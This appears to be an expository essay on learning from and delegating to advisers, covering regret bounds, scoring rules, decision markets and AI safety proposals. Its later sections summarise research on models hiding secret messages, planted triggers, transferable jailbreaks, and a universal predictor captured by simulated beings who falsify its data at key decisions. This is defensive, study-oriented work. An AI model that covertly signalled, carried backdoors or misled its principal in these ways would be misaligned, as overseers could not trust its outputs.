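The proof tracks the advisers' total weight, which starts at $N$ and can never fall below the weight of the best adviser. If the best adviser loses $L^*$ in total, its weight ends at $e^{-\eta L^*}$. Each round in which the learner expects to lose $\bar\ell$ multiplies the total weight by at most $e^{-\eta \bar\ell + \eta^2/8}$. If the learner expects to lose $L$ over all $T$ rounds, then $N e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8} \ge e^{-\eta L^*}$, and taking logarithms gives the bound. The proof holds wherever the losses come from, as long as the random draw in step 2 does not affect the losses in the same round.

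### An opponent that reacts

The guarantee is much less useful if the learner's actions affect later rounds. Suppose the learner plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit for tat, with one adviser who always recommends cooperating and another who always recommends defecting. In any given round, defecting scores 5 points rather than 3 if tit for tat cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if it defects. The defecting adviser therefore has the better record after every round, and Hedge soon follows it almost all the time. Tit for tat responds by defecting too. Over 1,000 rounds, Hedge averages about 1.1 points a round, while following the cooperating adviser throughout would have earned 3.

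Hedge's regret is still within its bound. Regret takes the opponent's moves as given, and against an opponent that mostly defects, cooperating would have earned less. A learner that cooperates throughout has high regret, because defecting against the opponent's cooperative moves would have earned 5 a round.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe the usual comparison as a peculiar situation in which the opponent reacts to the learner's actual moves while the learner secretly plays others. They propose *policy regret* instead. Let $\ell_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ be the loss in round $t$, which may depend on everything the learner has done so far. Policy regret is

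$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)\right] - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(y, \dots, y).$$

The second sum is what the learner would have lost by doing $y$ from the start, with the opponent reacting to that. Over 1,000 rounds against tit for tat, always defecting earns 1,004 and always cooperating earns 3,000. Measured in payoffs, the policy regret of always defecting is therefore 1,996, although its ordinary regret is zero.

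A learner can lower its ordinary regret by making the alternatives worse. Arora and colleagues imagine an opponent that always responds to one particular action by giving every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating that action loses 1 in nearly every round, but its regret hardly grows because the alternatives would have lost 1 in those rounds too. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent that adapts. For losses that the learner cannot influence, such as those from betting on the weather, ordinary regret and policy regret are the same.

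### Staying with an adviser for a stretch

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Suppose one of two possible first actions causes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does next, and the other causes no loss. The learner can't tell in advance which is which. Whatever probabilities it uses, some opponent of this kind gives it an expected total loss of about 500 or more over 1,000 rounds, when repeating the harmless action would have caused no loss.

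The situation improves if the opponent remembers only the last $m$ rounds. Arora and colleagues take an existing learning algorithm and make it hold each action for $\tau$ rounds. The algorithm then receives only the average loss over that stretch, as if it were a single round. Against tit for tat, which remembers one round, cooperating for a stretch of 20 rounds earns 60 if the learner was cooperating before and 57 if it was defecting, while defecting earns 24 or 20. The learner can now discover that cooperating is clearly better.

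The learner has to follow an adviser for the whole stretch, though, so each stretch is a short commitment with no override. A learner gets 0 in the first round when it returns to cooperation and 5 when it starts defecting. If it could reconsider after each round, it would be drawn back to defecting.

If the original algorithm has regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the new one has policy regret of at most

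$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The middle term arises because, for up to $m$ rounds after each switch, the opponent is still reacting to the previous action. Longer stretches reduce this term but give the learner fewer stretches to learn from. For a learner that chooses among a fixed list of actions and sees only its own losses, the best stretch length makes the bound grow with $T^{2/3}$, whereas Hedge's bound on ordinary regret grows with $T^{1/2}$. With two actions, a million rounds and an opponent that remembers one round, the best length is about 47 rounds and the main term of the bound is about 43,000. Hedge's bound for two advisers over the same number of rounds is about 590.

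Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo had already applied the idea to advisers. Their algorithm usually follows the adviser with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. It follows an adviser for one round the first time it picks that adviser, two rounds the second time, and so on, and judges the adviser by the reward over each whole stretch. As the stretches get longer, the opponent's initial reaction to the switch matters less.

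Their analysis assumes, as Arora and colleagues point out, that the learner can at any point find out what an action is worth by repeating it for long enough. This is true against tit for tat, which returns to cooperation once the learner does, but not against an opponent that defects forever after a single defection, because the first test of the defecting adviser ends cooperation for good.

### Advisers that promise a reward

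Both kinds of regret refer to rewards the learner did not get, and sometimes these rewards make little sense. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a certain 0.5 and a second option, which pays 1 if the agent's own program would choose the certain 0.5 and nothing otherwise. An agent that takes the 0.5 could apparently have had 1, and an agent that takes the second option gets 0 when it could have had 0.5. Either way, its regret is 0.5 in every round, unless it can randomize in a way that the second option's payoff doesn't depend on.

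Randomizing does not always help either. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes the first of two options with probability $p$. That option pays $1/4 + p/2$, and the second always pays $p/4$ more. An agent that always takes the first option gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25. An agent that never takes it has no regret but gets only 0.25, the lowest possible reward.

Oesterheld and colleagues define a *boundedly rational inductive agent* without referring to rewards that it did not get. Each adviser recommends an action and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses an action and gives its own estimate of the reward. It must meet two conditions:

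- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If an adviser keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing that adviser by doing what it recommends. Over these tests, the adviser's rewards must fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

So the agent can turn down a better offer only if it has good evidence that following the adviser earns less than the adviser promises. Promises also let the agent compare advisers it has tested under different conditions. Suppose each round offers a list of numbers, and the agent receives whichever number it picks. An adviser that always recommends the largest number will have a low average if the agent tests it only on lists of small numbers. But it can promise the largest number on each list and always keep that promise.

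One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction in every round, much as a logical inductor runs a market:

1. Each adviser bids the reward it promises, or all the money it has if that is less.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every adviser receives a small allowance. In round $n$, for example, the $i$th adviser could receive $1/(n i^2)$.

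Suppose an honest adviser promises 0.5 and always delivers it, while a boastful one promises 0.9 and delivers 0.2. Once the honest adviser has saved 0.5, it can bid that much in every round. The boastful adviser can then win only when it has more than 0.5, and it loses more than 0.3 each time it wins. If it receives $1/n$ in round $n$, it needs more rounds each time to recover the loss. After winning in round 100, it can win again in about round 135, then in about round 182.

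The allowances keep the agent from permanently dismissing an adviser because of a few bad results. Because no adviser can go into debt, the agent can overestimate its rewards by at most the total of all allowances. With the allowances above, that total is about 12 after 1,000 rounds, even with infinitely many advisers. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its advisers, though Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same amount isn't enough.

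They also prove that if some option guarantees a certain reward and is easy to identify, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. An adviser that recommends this option and promises the guaranteed reward never breaks its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. In the example with a certain reward of 0.5, the agent therefore learns to take that reward nearly every time. It learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. If an option's reward is a distant binary digit of pi that no method within the agent's means can predict, the agent learns to value the option at 0.5 and to prefer a certain reward of 0.6. These results hold only in the long run, and the agent may do badly at first.

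The agent also does badly against tit for tat if it treats each round as a separate decision. An adviser can truthfully promise a payoff of 5 for defecting if the agent cooperated in the previous round, and 1 if it defected. The agent has to match these promises, so it learns to always defect. To avoid this, it would have to treat a series of rounds as one decision, as de Farias and Megiddo do.

Two agents of this kind can nevertheless learn to cooperate. Suppose both nearly always cooperate and estimate that they will get 2. Each must occasionally test an adviser that recommends defecting and promises 5. If those tests happen only in rounds when the other agent defects, defecting earns 1 each time and the adviser loses credibility. Oesterheld and colleagues use this idea to prove a folk theorem. Play between two such agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each of them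 more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. No such agent ends up with less than that guarantee, as long as its advisers include the simplest fixed rules.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but the proof has the agents coordinate their tests without explaining how they would come to do this. Another pair could cooperate in one round out of a hundred, defect in the rest, and average only 1.02 each.

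*Tiling Without Omniscience* uses these agents to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax, the assumption the third tiling theorem depends on most. If an updateless agent undervalues its later self's choice by some amount, its preference for modifying itself can be at most that large. The argument is that this shortfall shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns from repeated decisions, but this requires further assumptions about how the agent's choices on different occasions are related.

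### Averaging two good forecasters

A principal could combine several advisers instead of picking one, for instance by averaging their probabilities. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this is riskier than it looks. Their advisers are *calibrated*, which means that when an adviser gives events a probability of 70%, 70% of those events happen. A fixed rule turns the advisers' probabilities into a yes or no answer, and the paper calls the rule reliable if, in every possible situation, it is right at least as often as the least accurate adviser.

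That is a low standard, but the only rules that meet it always follow the same adviser, with two small exceptions. If that adviser says exactly 50%, the rule can give either answer, as long as it always gives the same one. The rule can also follow another adviser who is completely certain.

An example shows how averaging fails. Suppose two forecasters give these probabilities of rain over ten days:

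| Weather | Days | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dry** | 2 | 7/9 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| **Rain** | 7 | 7/9 | 1 | 8/9 |
| **Rain** | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Both forecasters are calibrated. When A says 7/9, it rains on seven days out of nine, and when B says 1/3, it rains on one day out of three. The average is above one half every day, so a principal who uses it always predicts rain and is wrong twice in ten days. A is also wrong twice, and B once. If the forecasters then swap roles for ten more days, each is wrong three times in the 20 days, and the average is wrong four times. Following whichever forecaster is more confident gives the same four errors.

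The general proof works the same way. For each adviser that a rule sometimes disagrees with, Peng and colleagues construct a situation in which the rule does worse than that adviser and no better than the others. They then mix these situations together.

Someone who knew all these figures could have Total Trust in either forecaster about rain. But it never rains on days when A says 7/9 and B says 1/3, so someone who knows both forecasts can't take A's 7/9 as the chance of rain. Even a forecast of 95% can be badly wrong given what the other adviser said. Only certainty is safe, so one workable arrangement is to let one adviser decide and allow the other to step in only for errors that it is certain about.

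There are other ways to avoid the theorem's result. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. A principal with enough past results can learn which combinations of forecasts to believe, and Hedge also relies on past results. The theorem also counts only right and wrong answers. If you score probabilities by squared error instead, the average of two forecasters' probabilities has an error no larger than that of the worse forecaster.

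Even a second adviser who knows more may not be worth consulting, because information has no value if it can't change the action, as in Good's theorem. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) compared an AI model's readings of 500 chest X-rays with those of five radiologists. When the rule was to treat only patients at least five-sixths likely to have a condition, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated value in 97.4% of the cases where it differed most from the model's. With a threshold of one half, the figure was only 11.2%.

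### Acting only when the leading models agree

A regret of 34 over 1,000 rounds may be acceptable if a unit of loss is a dollar, but not if it is a fatal accident. With an extra 3.4% chance of disaster in every round, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is less than one in a thousand trillion. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try everything, which makes sense only if the learner can recover from every mistake.

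Being able to ask a mentor what to do is not enough, in general, to keep an agent from causing a catastrophe. If the agent asks less and less often, then in the worst case it is provably almost certain to cause one, even if the mentor would surely have avoided it. The agent can do better if what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, and if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough for an ordinary online learner to pick up. It can then bring both its total extra risk and its rate of asking towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The agent has to judge which situations are similar, and the mentor has to be available whenever the agent meets a new one.

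An agent can also decide when to ask a mentor by comparing its own models of the world. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps the most likely models that together make up, say, 95% of its belief. It judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result. If three models predict rewards of 10, 9 and 8 for one plan and 20, 20 and 0 for another, it chooses the first. It asks the mentor when every plan has a worst case of zero, or when it seems likely enough that the mentor could do much better.

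This protects against disasters that nobody thought to describe. For any event that has never happened, the agent can model a world that matches the real one until the event occurs and gives zero reward from then on. No observation can rule this world out before the event happens. As long as it remains among the leading models, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, provided that recognizing the event takes no more computation than the agent's models allow. The agent also eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks the mentor less and less often.

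The method requires far too much computation except with very simple models, and the true world has to be among them. The level of pessimism may also have to be extreme. Suppose the agent initially gives the true world a probability of 1%, and the imagined world a thousandth of that. The bound then guarantees a 99% chance of avoiding the event only if the leading models make up at least 99.99999% of the agent's belief. The rule also discourages harmless novelty, because it treats everything unprecedented alike.

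Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply agreement more directly, in an agent that only tries to copy a demonstrator. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns to the demonstrator choosing it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.5 each, the agent takes the first action with probability 0.5, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2.

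This limits how likely the agent is to bring about something the demonstrator almost never would. In a toy example, the agent learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 32,768 time steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The general guarantee, which limits the expected sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, is much weaker. With two actions, a 1% initial probability for the correct model, and a setting that keeps that model among the leaders with 99% probability, the limit is about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup>. The guarantee also requires one of the models to describe the demonstrator exactly.

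When there is no mentor to ask, the rule can abstain. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes an algorithm that does this with several AI models, at least $s$ of which are assumed to be safe. The algorithm takes an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model gives it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After $R$ failed attempts, it abstains.

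Suppose there are three models and $s$ is 2. If they assign an answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the algorithm accepts it only one time in six, because the answer comes mostly from one model. If all three assign it the same probability, the algorithm always accepts it. This helps against a model that hides a secret message in an innocent-looking picture. It may be impossible to detect the message by inspecting the picture, but the algorithm would rarely accept it because the other models would hardly ever have produced exactly that picture.

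The chance of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models. If $R = 10$ and those models give an unsafe answer once in a million times, the chance is at most one in 100,000. But even safe models may rarely produce the same text, in which case the algorithm will seldom answer. Ten attempts all fail about 11% of the time if each has a 20% chance of success, and about 90% of the time if each has a 1% chance.

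Agreement protects the principal only from faults that the models don't share. In the example with three models, an attacker using a hidden trigger would have to plant the same one in at least two of them. Many prompts that trick one language model into unsafe behaviour also work on others, so the rule offers little protection against them.

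## Advisers with aims of their own

A principal that judges advisers by their record assumes that their advice won't change once the principal starts to follow it, but an adviser with its own aims has a reason to change its advice then. Owners gained by appointing managers whose aims differed from theirs, but only because a rival responded. Without a rival, different aims usually only hurt the principal, and the principal still has to decide how much to leave to the adviser.

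### Putting a cap on discretion

Bengt Holmström posed this problem in 1977. Suppose a firm's owner must choose how much to invest. The best amount for the owner is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and only the manager knows what it is. The owner's loss is the square of the distance between the amount invested and the best amount. The manager always wants to invest 0.2 more than is best for the owner, and the owner can't change this with a bonus.

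An owner who ignores the manager does best by investing 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the manager decides, the amount is always 0.2 too high, so the loss is 0.04. The owner therefore loses less from the manager's bias than from ignorance.

The owner can do better still by setting a limit. A manager with full discretion sometimes invests more than 1, which is never right for the owner. Under a cap of $c$, the manager invests exactly $c$ whenever the best amount is above $c - 0.2$. In those cases the best amount averages $(c - 0.2 + 1)/2$, and the owner would like the cap to equal this average, which gives $c = 0.8$. When the best amount is below 0.6, the owner still loses 0.04. When it is above 0.6, the firm invests 0.8 and is off by at most 0.2 in either direction. The average loss is

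$$0.6 \times 0.04 + \int_{0.6}^{1} (\theta - 0.8)^2\, d\theta \approx 0.029.$$

Holmström proved that no other set of permitted amounts does better in this case. With a bias of $b$ instead of 0.2, the best cap is $1-b$ and the average loss is $b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3$. A capped manager is better than no manager for any bias below 0.5, but a manager with full discretion is better than none only for a bias below about 0.29.

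Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, show that a cap is the best arrangement for most common distributions if the bias is small. But if small investments are nearly always right and the probability that a larger one is right falls quickly compared with the bias, the owner does best to give the manager no say.

### An owner who can overrule

The cap works only if it binds the owner too. A manager who invests 0.5 reveals that the best amount is 0.3, and the owner would then like to cut it to 0.3. A manager who expects this will ask for more than 0.5, and the owner can no longer tell from the request what the best amount is.

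Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much an adviser can convey when the listener is free to do anything with the advice. With a bias of 0.2, the manager can credibly say only whether the best amount is below or above 0.1, and the owner then invests 0.05 or 0.55. If the best amount is exactly 0.1, the manager wants 0.3, which is equally far from both investments, so the manager has no reason to lie about which side of 0.1 the best amount is on. The owner's average loss is 0.061, more than twice the loss under the cap.

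Holmström described delegation as equivalent to asking for information and "promising to act on the information in a particular way". In a firm, the owner can usually break such a promise. Alonso and Matouschek quote a description of delegated authority as "loaned, not owned". They ask when an owner who deals with a series of managers will keep the promise anyway. The owner can gain up to 0.04 once by overruling a manager. If later managers then stop trusting the owner, the owner loses 0.061 instead of 0.029 on each later decision. The owner will keep to the cap if the next decision matters at least 56% as much as the present one. Alonso and Matouschek find that an owner who cares less about the future can credibly offer managers only a few amounts to choose from, such as a small project or a large one.

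Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off than giving it up, unless the two sides want very different things. This result depends on there being many possible decisions. *Accept or reject* studies a project that the principal can only approve or turn down, and finds that listening to advice can lead to the same outcome as handing over the decision. The adviser recommends some bad projects along with the good ones, but not so many that the principal would do better to refuse them all. An override then adds nothing, much as when a principal with Total Trust hears a recommendation between two options.

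Consulting a second adviser can also help. Valsecchi's *Learning from Experts* (2018) describes a model in which two experts who both know the truth speak one after the other. The principal never learns everything, but always gains from hearing both if one expert wants more than the principal does and the other wants less.

### Why a small bias can help

All this assumes that the manager already knows the best amount. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, consider a manager who has to make an effort to learn it, and who will skip that effort if guessing is attractive enough. The owner can make guessing less attractive by forbidding the amounts that an uninformed manager would choose.

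An unbiased manager who is ignorant would invest 0.5, so the owner could forbid everything between 0.4 and 0.6. If the manager still fails to find out, the firm invests 0.4 or 0.6, and the expected loss for both owner and manager is 0.01 higher than at 0.5.

Now suppose the manager wants 0.1 more than the owner. An ignorant manager would choose 0.6, so the owner forbids everything between 0.5 and 0.7. A manager who fails to find out the best amount can then settle for 0.5, which is 0.01 worse for the manager but is what an ignorant owner would have chosen. The ban still hurts the owner when the manager knows the best amount and it lies in the forbidden range. But Ball and Gao prove that when the effort needed to find out the best amount falls within a certain range, the owner prefers a slightly biased manager to an unbiased one.

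### Talking down the best option

Some advisers don't care what the principal does and only want to be paid for accuracy. Suppose a company asks an adviser to forecast each of two projects' chance of success, and promises to carry out the one with the higher forecast. It will then pay the adviser 1 minus the squared error of the forecast for that project, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. It can't check the other forecast, because it never carries out the other project.

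For a single event that the company couldn't influence, this payment would encourage honesty. If the true chance is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the adviser expects

$$1 - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2,$$

which is largest when $p$ equals $q$. But suppose the adviser knows that project A has a 60% chance of success and project B a 10% chance. If it reports both honestly, the company chooses A and the adviser expects 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. If it claims that A has only a 5% chance, the company chooses B and the adviser expects 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Its forecast for B is honest, and nobody will ever test its forecast for A. The company's chance of success has fallen from 60% to 10%.

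The adviser favors B because its outcome is predictable, and a project that will almost certainly fail is as easy to forecast as one that will almost certainly succeed. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified the problem in 2010. As *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) recounts, they proved that no symmetric scoring rule can solve it if the principal always takes the option with the highest forecast. The problem does not arise if the principal will learn the right answer whatever it does, just as someone advised to take an umbrella will find out whether it rains even if they leave it at home.

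Concern for reputation can also distort advice that a client always follows. In *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022), an adviser can say "do it" or add a condition, such as "do it if the test is positive". Plain advice is right half the time. Conditional advice is always right if the adviser is competent and right half the time if not, so it is right 75% of the time when the adviser has an even chance of being competent. But if conditional advice turns out wrong, the client knows that the adviser is incompetent and hires someone else. The client learns nothing about the adviser from plain advice, so the adviser keeps the job. An adviser who cares more about keeping the job than about being right will therefore leave out the condition.

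### Choosing at random, or paying in shares

One fix is for the company to give every project some chance of selection. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) proposes choosing at random, usually picking the project with the best forecast, and dividing the adviser's payment by the probability of choosing the project that was selected. If the company chooses B with a probability of 0.01, it pays 100 times as much for the forecast when it does. The larger payment offsets the low probability, so the adviser expects the same total as if the company had tested both forecasts. In the example, an honest adviser then expects 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67. Claiming that A has a 5% chance lowers this by $0.55^2$, to about 1.37, and the adviser no longer gains by steering the choice.

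Chen and colleagues prove that a principal who wants to guarantee honest forecasts for every option must be willing to carry out any of them, including one it has just learned is terrible. With a 1% chance of choosing B, the company loses only half a percentage point of success on average, but it might have to pay 100 times the normal fee. A higher chance would make the fee less extreme but the decisions worse. The company must also be bound by the draw. If the adviser expects it to reject A whenever the draw picks A despite a bad forecast, the adviser can again safely give a false forecast for A.

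A second repair is to give the adviser a share in the result. An adviser who receives 5% of whatever the project earns wants the company to choose the best project. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that the company can also learn how good the adviser thinks that project is by selling shares at a rising price. Suppose a full share pays 1 if the project succeeds. The adviser can buy any fraction of a share, and the price per full share rises steadily from 0 to 1 as that fraction grows. An adviser who recommends A will keep buying until the price reaches 0.6, the adviser's estimate of A's chance of success. The purchase costs 0.18 and has an expected value of 0.36, so the expected profit is 0.18. Recommending B would bring an expected profit of only 0.005.

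The company can use this method without ever choosing at random, but it learns much less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, to always get the best recommendation, the company can't reward the adviser for any information about the recommended option's results except their expected value. For example, if it also paid for a good forecast of how much the results might vary, the adviser would again lean towards options that are easy to forecast. The company also can't let an adviser bet against the project, because that adviser would profit by recommending a bad one.

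The same theorem generally prevents a company with several advisers from paying the most to whoever changes its mind most, though it might want to. An adviser must earn the same from two pieces of evidence that lead them to expect the same result, even if one completely changes the company's choice and the other only confirms it. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting the size of each adviser's stake beforehand, according to how useful their information is likely to be.

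A share may also be too small to outweigh the adviser's other interests. With a 5% stake, the adviser expects 0.03 from A and 0.005 from B, so a commission of 0.03 from the supplier of B would change the recommendation. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating advisers for what they lose when the principal makes a choice they dislike. The principal must then know how much they lose, and the method covers only forecasts of things that the decision doesn't affect.

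### What the prices in a decision market mean

Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organizations use a *decision market*, in which many advisers buy and sell claims on how each option would turn out. The organization chooses the option with the best price and cancels all trades on the others.

Traders can still have an incentive to mislead. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the market gives a solar investment a 2/3 chance of profit and a wind investment a 2/5 chance. The last trader knows that solar's true chance is only 1/3. If this trader corrects the solar price, the company invests in wind, cancels the solar trades and pays nothing for the correction. If the trader also pushes the wind price down to zero, the company invests in solar, and the trader expects to gain 2/9 from correcting the solar price. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022),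 which uses software agents as traders, avoids this by scaling payments as Chen and colleagues do.

Even when traders are honest, market prices may not show what a decision would cause. Suppose a company will earn 100 if demand is strong and 40 if it is weak, with equal probability, and that expanding would lower its earnings by 5 in both cases. The board has private sales figures, so traders think it will expand 80% of the time if demand is strong and 20% of the time if it is weak. If the company expands, demand is therefore probably strong, and a claim on its earnings is worth 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 35 = 83. If it doesn't expand, the claim is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52. The claim is worth 31 more if the company expands, even though expanding would lower earnings by 5.

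If the board instead bound itself to follow the prices and ignore its own figures, its decision would no longer reveal anything about demand. The prices would then be 65 and 70, and the board would correctly decide not to expand. Here the override makes the advice misleading, because traders allow for how the board will use that advice.

Binding the board is not enough if news can still arrive. Suppose project X is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and project Y is worth 60 for certain. A test will reveal X's value shortly before the market closes. The company will choose X only if it is worth 100 and will otherwise cancel the trades in X, so traders will pay up to 100 for X even before the test. If the company trusted this early price and chose X at once, it could expect only 50, less than the 60 it would get from Y.

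Defenders of decision markets reply that only the last price matters, and that it is accurate if the traders know by then everything the decision is based on. The company can announce when it will decide and let insiders trade. It could also make a few decisions at random and honour only those trades, since a random choice reveals nothing about demand. But this has the same drawback as the repair by Chen and colleagues. A price therefore describes only the cases in which the company takes the option, as the critics say, though the company can sometimes arrange for those cases to be typical.

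Some people would not count the difference as an error. In Newcomb's problem, a decision market would price taking one box at about 1,000,000 and taking both at about 1,000. Someone who favours taking one box would say these are the right numbers to act on.

### A goal defined by a computation that nobody runs

A principal can commit to following a delegate that will never run. In *indirect normativity*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, designers specify an AI system's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of writing down the values themselves, as EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains.

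Paul Christiano offered a precise version in 2012. The goal is whatever a particular person would write down as the goal after thinking about it for as long as they liked, in a safe setting and with enormous computing power. No computer could carry this out, but the AI system doesn't need the exact answer. It can estimate what the person would conclude, just as it can give a probability to a distant digit of pi. Suppose it is deciding whether to drain a marsh, and estimates an 80% chance that the person would eventually rate this at +1 and a 20% chance of −10. Leaving the marsh alone rates 0. The expected rating for draining it is −1.2, so the system leaves it alone and perhaps tries to find out more.

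Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* extends the idea from outcomes to actions. To build a system that chooses the action with the best expected outcome, designers still have to specify what "expected" means and how to imagine an action the system doesn't take. They could instead define an action's value as how good the person would judge it to be after reflection, which leaves the decision theory as well as the values to the same process.

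In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano called his proposal the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if pursued without restrictions, but he didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. The person might change beyond recognition, or go mad, during so much reflection, and the principal would be bound by the result. Different ideal conditions could also produce different answers, and the principal has to choose the conditions before knowing how they affect the answer.

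The definition also has to identify the person mathematically. One way is to record a great deal of their behaviour and use a very general method to predict what they would write next. The goal then depends on those predictions.

### Reasoners inside a universal predictor

The most general method of this kind uses the *Solomonoff prior*. It starts with every possible computer program and discards those that don't reproduce the data seen so far. It weights the rest by length, halving the weight for every extra bit, and predicts by weighted vote. A program's running time doesn't affect its weight.

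In 2016 Christiano argued that such a predictor could fall under the control of intelligent beings simulated by some of its own programs. Mark Xu set out the argument at greater length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Its main premises are:

1. Some very short programs describe whole universes with simple laws. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few rules, shows how much complexity simple laws can produce.
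2. Intelligent beings with preferences evolve in some of these universes.
3. They work out that people elsewhere are making important decisions with this kind of predictor, and they want to influence those decisions.
4. They arrange for some easily described part of their universe to display the data that the predictor is trying to match. A program that simulates their universe and reads off that part then predicts well.
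5. Together, such programs have at least as much weight as the honest ones.

The beings display accurate data until a decision that matters to them comes up, and then they falsify the data. The predictor would then be a delegate with aims of its own, even though nobody gave it those aims.

The fifth premise is more plausible than it first seems, because a program with a whole civilization in it needs to contain only the laws that produce the civilization. An honest program also has to describe a universe, and then specify where in it to find the data, such as the signal from one particular camera. Suppose specifying that location takes 60 bits, while the beings in the other program can pick a place that takes only 20. If they display a million data streams there, specifying which one to read takes another 20 bits, for a total of 40. Other things being equal, their program is 20 bits shorter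 than the honest one and has about a million times its weight. If they displayed a quadrillion streams, the total would be about 70 bits, and the honest program would have about a thousand times the weight of theirs. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

The beings therefore have to choose their targets well. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* suggests that they could sample civilizations that use such predictors, and favour those whose universes have a high weight and whose decisions are most worth influencing. One reply is that if "data on which important decisions depend" is easy to describe, an honest program could also look for such data, without any civilization to do the searching. Supporters answer that a program would have to spell out what "important" means, whereas the beings can work it out for themselves.

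Another objection is that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that, strictly speaking, beings inside a program therefore can't use it or simulate anyone who does. But real principals can't use it either. They have to use approximations, which the beings might be able to simulate. An approximation also has limited time, and one that counted running time against a program would penalize simulated universes heavily. If it divided each program's weight by the number of steps, a simulation of $10^{40}$ steps would lose as much weight as if its program were 133 bits longer. This penalty would not help if the honest program also had to simulate a universe to predict the camera.

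How the predictor weights programs is part of its definition. Nobody has exhibited a short program containing beings who would try to influence the predictor, and it is conjecture that such programs exist and outweigh the programs without such beings.

Even if the conjecture is true, the beings can mislead the predictor only a limited number of times. Suppose the honest program is always right and begins with a millionth of the total weight, and the predictor forecasts each bit by weighted majority. Every mistake eliminates programs with at least half of the remaining weight, so there can be at most 20 mistakes. Like Hedge's guarantee, this one is of little help if the first mistake is a catastrophe.

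A principal could instead ask a person whenever the leading programs disagree, as Cohen and his colleagues propose for imitating a demonstrator. The programs would have to disagree when the beings changed the data. But this method helps only if the honest program is among the leading ones, which is doubtful if it has a millionth of the weight.
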